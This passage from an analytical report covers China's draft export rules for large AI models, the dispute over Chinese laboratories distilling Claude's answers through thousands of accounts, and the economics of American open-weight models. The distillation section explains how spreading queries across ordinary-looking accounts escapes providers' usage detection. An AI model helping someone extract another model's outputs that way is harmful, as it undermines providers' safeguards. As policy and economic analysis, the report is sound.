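The limit on parameters is the easiest to check. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and the Qwen 3.8 model that Alibaba previewed in July has 2.4 trillion, so successors of the same size would be over the limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under it. The limit on training is harder to reach. A common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

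A developer training a model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion to train R1's base model.

Developers could still export restricted technology under a licence. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said in an interview carried by 凤凰网 (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026) that those who publish AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as they applied. The rules would not cover technology that is already public, so they would not affect existing copies of Kimi and GLM. Nor would they cover access to a restricted model through an API, a website or an app.

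The draft restricts private installations most. A Chinese developer that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would be exporting technology and would need a licence, though it could get an automatic one for its own cloud abroad. For example, a German manufacturer might have to wait for approval before Alibaba could install a large unpublished Qwen model in its factory, but it would not need approval to download published weights.

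Some models could be banned outright, including those trained on what China classes as "core data" and agents built mainly for defence. The draft also restricts technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it was so good at finding them, so a future model of that kind could force a decision on an export licence.

Until final rules take effect, exporters have to register any transfer of the listed technologies. The public consultation ends on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week of the draft, the CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad. Beijing appears to want the models to spread for now, but it will have a list of restricted models and a licensing system, and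 it could make publication harder by ending the automatic licences.

### The dispute over distillation

American laboratories could also slow the supply of good open models if those models depend on copying American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. Outsiders cannot check these figures, which come from Anthropic's own account records. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of similar conduct. OpenAI has made a similar complaint, according to Fortune (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in April that Chinese companies had extracted American capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud". China's Commerce Ministry has said such accusations have no factual basis.

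If the figures are right, each account held about 670 exchanges on average. A programmer could reach that number in ordinary work, so a provider that looks only for very busy accounts would miss many of these. The answers would also have been cheap. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens and cost about $800,000 at $25 per million tokens.

Those 32 billion tokens are about a fifth of one per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. They could not replace that first stage of training, but they could be very useful in later stages. A developer can send Claude a large set of tasks, keep the answers that pass a check, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the cost of finding good solutions by trial and error or paying experts to write them.

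Distillation would keep the gap between open and closed models short. A laboratory can start collecting answers on the day Anthropic releases a model. If it needs one month to collect them and two to train on them, it could have much of the new ability after three months. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. A laboratory that only copied would stay behind, since it can learn only from models that are already on sale. The measured delay of about three months fits this account, but it fits independent progress equally well.

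Copied answers may help less with long tasks. A model trained on Claude's finished work sees mostly situations that Claude reached by working well. When it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that its training data hardly covers, and it may make another. Small differences in reliability then add up. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from an error, completes a task of 200 steps with a probability of

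0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 82 per cent. To learn to recover from mistakes, a model has to attempt long tasks itself and get feedback, as Cursor's did when it trained in a copy of the product. That takes a lot of computing, which distillation was supposed to save.

Amazon's test of very long tasks seems to fit, because Kimi K3.1 Pro completed far fewer of them than Claude Fable 5.2. But Amazon's own Ergo did only slightly better than Kimi, so the weakness may come from less computing power or less training on such tasks, whatever the source of the training data.

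American providers are trying to make copying harder. A Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore reports that leading developers have started to share information about suspected distillation, and that a draft bill and a House report both encouraged a government-backed centre for the same purpose. The House report also acknowledged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had focused on models that need little computing power. If so, ending distillation would slow these laboratories but not stop them.

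The dispute adds a small legal risk for companies that use Chinese models. Moonshot's licence, like the MIT licence, excludes the developer's liability, so if a court found that Moonshot had built K3 unlawfully, businesses using the model could not expect Moonshot to pay their costs.

### American open-weight models

American open models offer some protection against all of these changes because they depend on neither Beijing nor Moonshot. The companies behind the four best-known efforts have different reasons for publishing their models.

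The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss has about 117 billion parameters. Gpt-oss uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use, as the MIT licence does, and also explicitly licenses contributors' patents to users. OpenAI can use gpt-oss to reach customers who need to run a model on their own machines, but it has little reason to make it as good as the models it sells. Newer open models have long since outperformed gpt-oss.

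**Nvidia's Nemotron** models come under Nvidia's own licence, which permits commercial use. Nvidia gains when more companies run their own models because it sells the chips for running them. Buyers of Siemens's chip-design software, for example, can run Nemotron themselves.

**Inkling**, from the start-up Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters, handles both images and text, and is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, it would need 488 GB and fit on a standard server with eight 80 GB chips, whereas K3 would not fit. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning models, so each company that adapts Inkling is a possible customer.

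**Amazon's Ergo** is the strongest of the four, though it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon earns money by renting out computing, and it does not have to pay Moonshot when customers use Ergo. If Amazon had to give up 30 per cent of its revenue from K3, it would keep $10.50 of every $15 customers paid for output. It could charge $10.50 for the same amount of output from Ergo and earn as much, provided that Ergo cost no more to run.

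Amazon and Nvidia have more reason than OpenAI to bring open models close to the frontier, since neither depends mainly on selling access to a closed model of its own. But American companies can change course too. Meta published the Llama models that many Chinese laboratories first built on, and it now also sells closed Muse Spark models.

Successful American open models would help the American industry, but Anthropic would still lose the work. Customers who worry about Chinese supply could stay with an American model, and more of the spending would go to American clouds and chip makers. The next table shows the example of a customer who pays Anthropic $1 million a year and finds that an open model can do the same job for $300,000.

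| Customer's choice | Anthropic | Other American companies | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, bought directly | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Ergo from Amazon | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| GLM-5.2 from an American host | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Kimi K3 from an American host that pays a 30 per cent share | $0 | $210,000 | $90,000 |
| Kimi K3 from Moonshot | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

Anthropic loses $1 million in every case except the first. Other American companies earn the same from GLM-5.2 as from Ergo, because Z.ai collects nothing from the host. Replacing GLM with Ergo would give the customer an American source for the next version but would bring no money back to Anthropic. Ergo could cost Anthropic more than GLM does, because a defence contractor or a cautious bank that would never have used a Chinese model can use one from Amazon.
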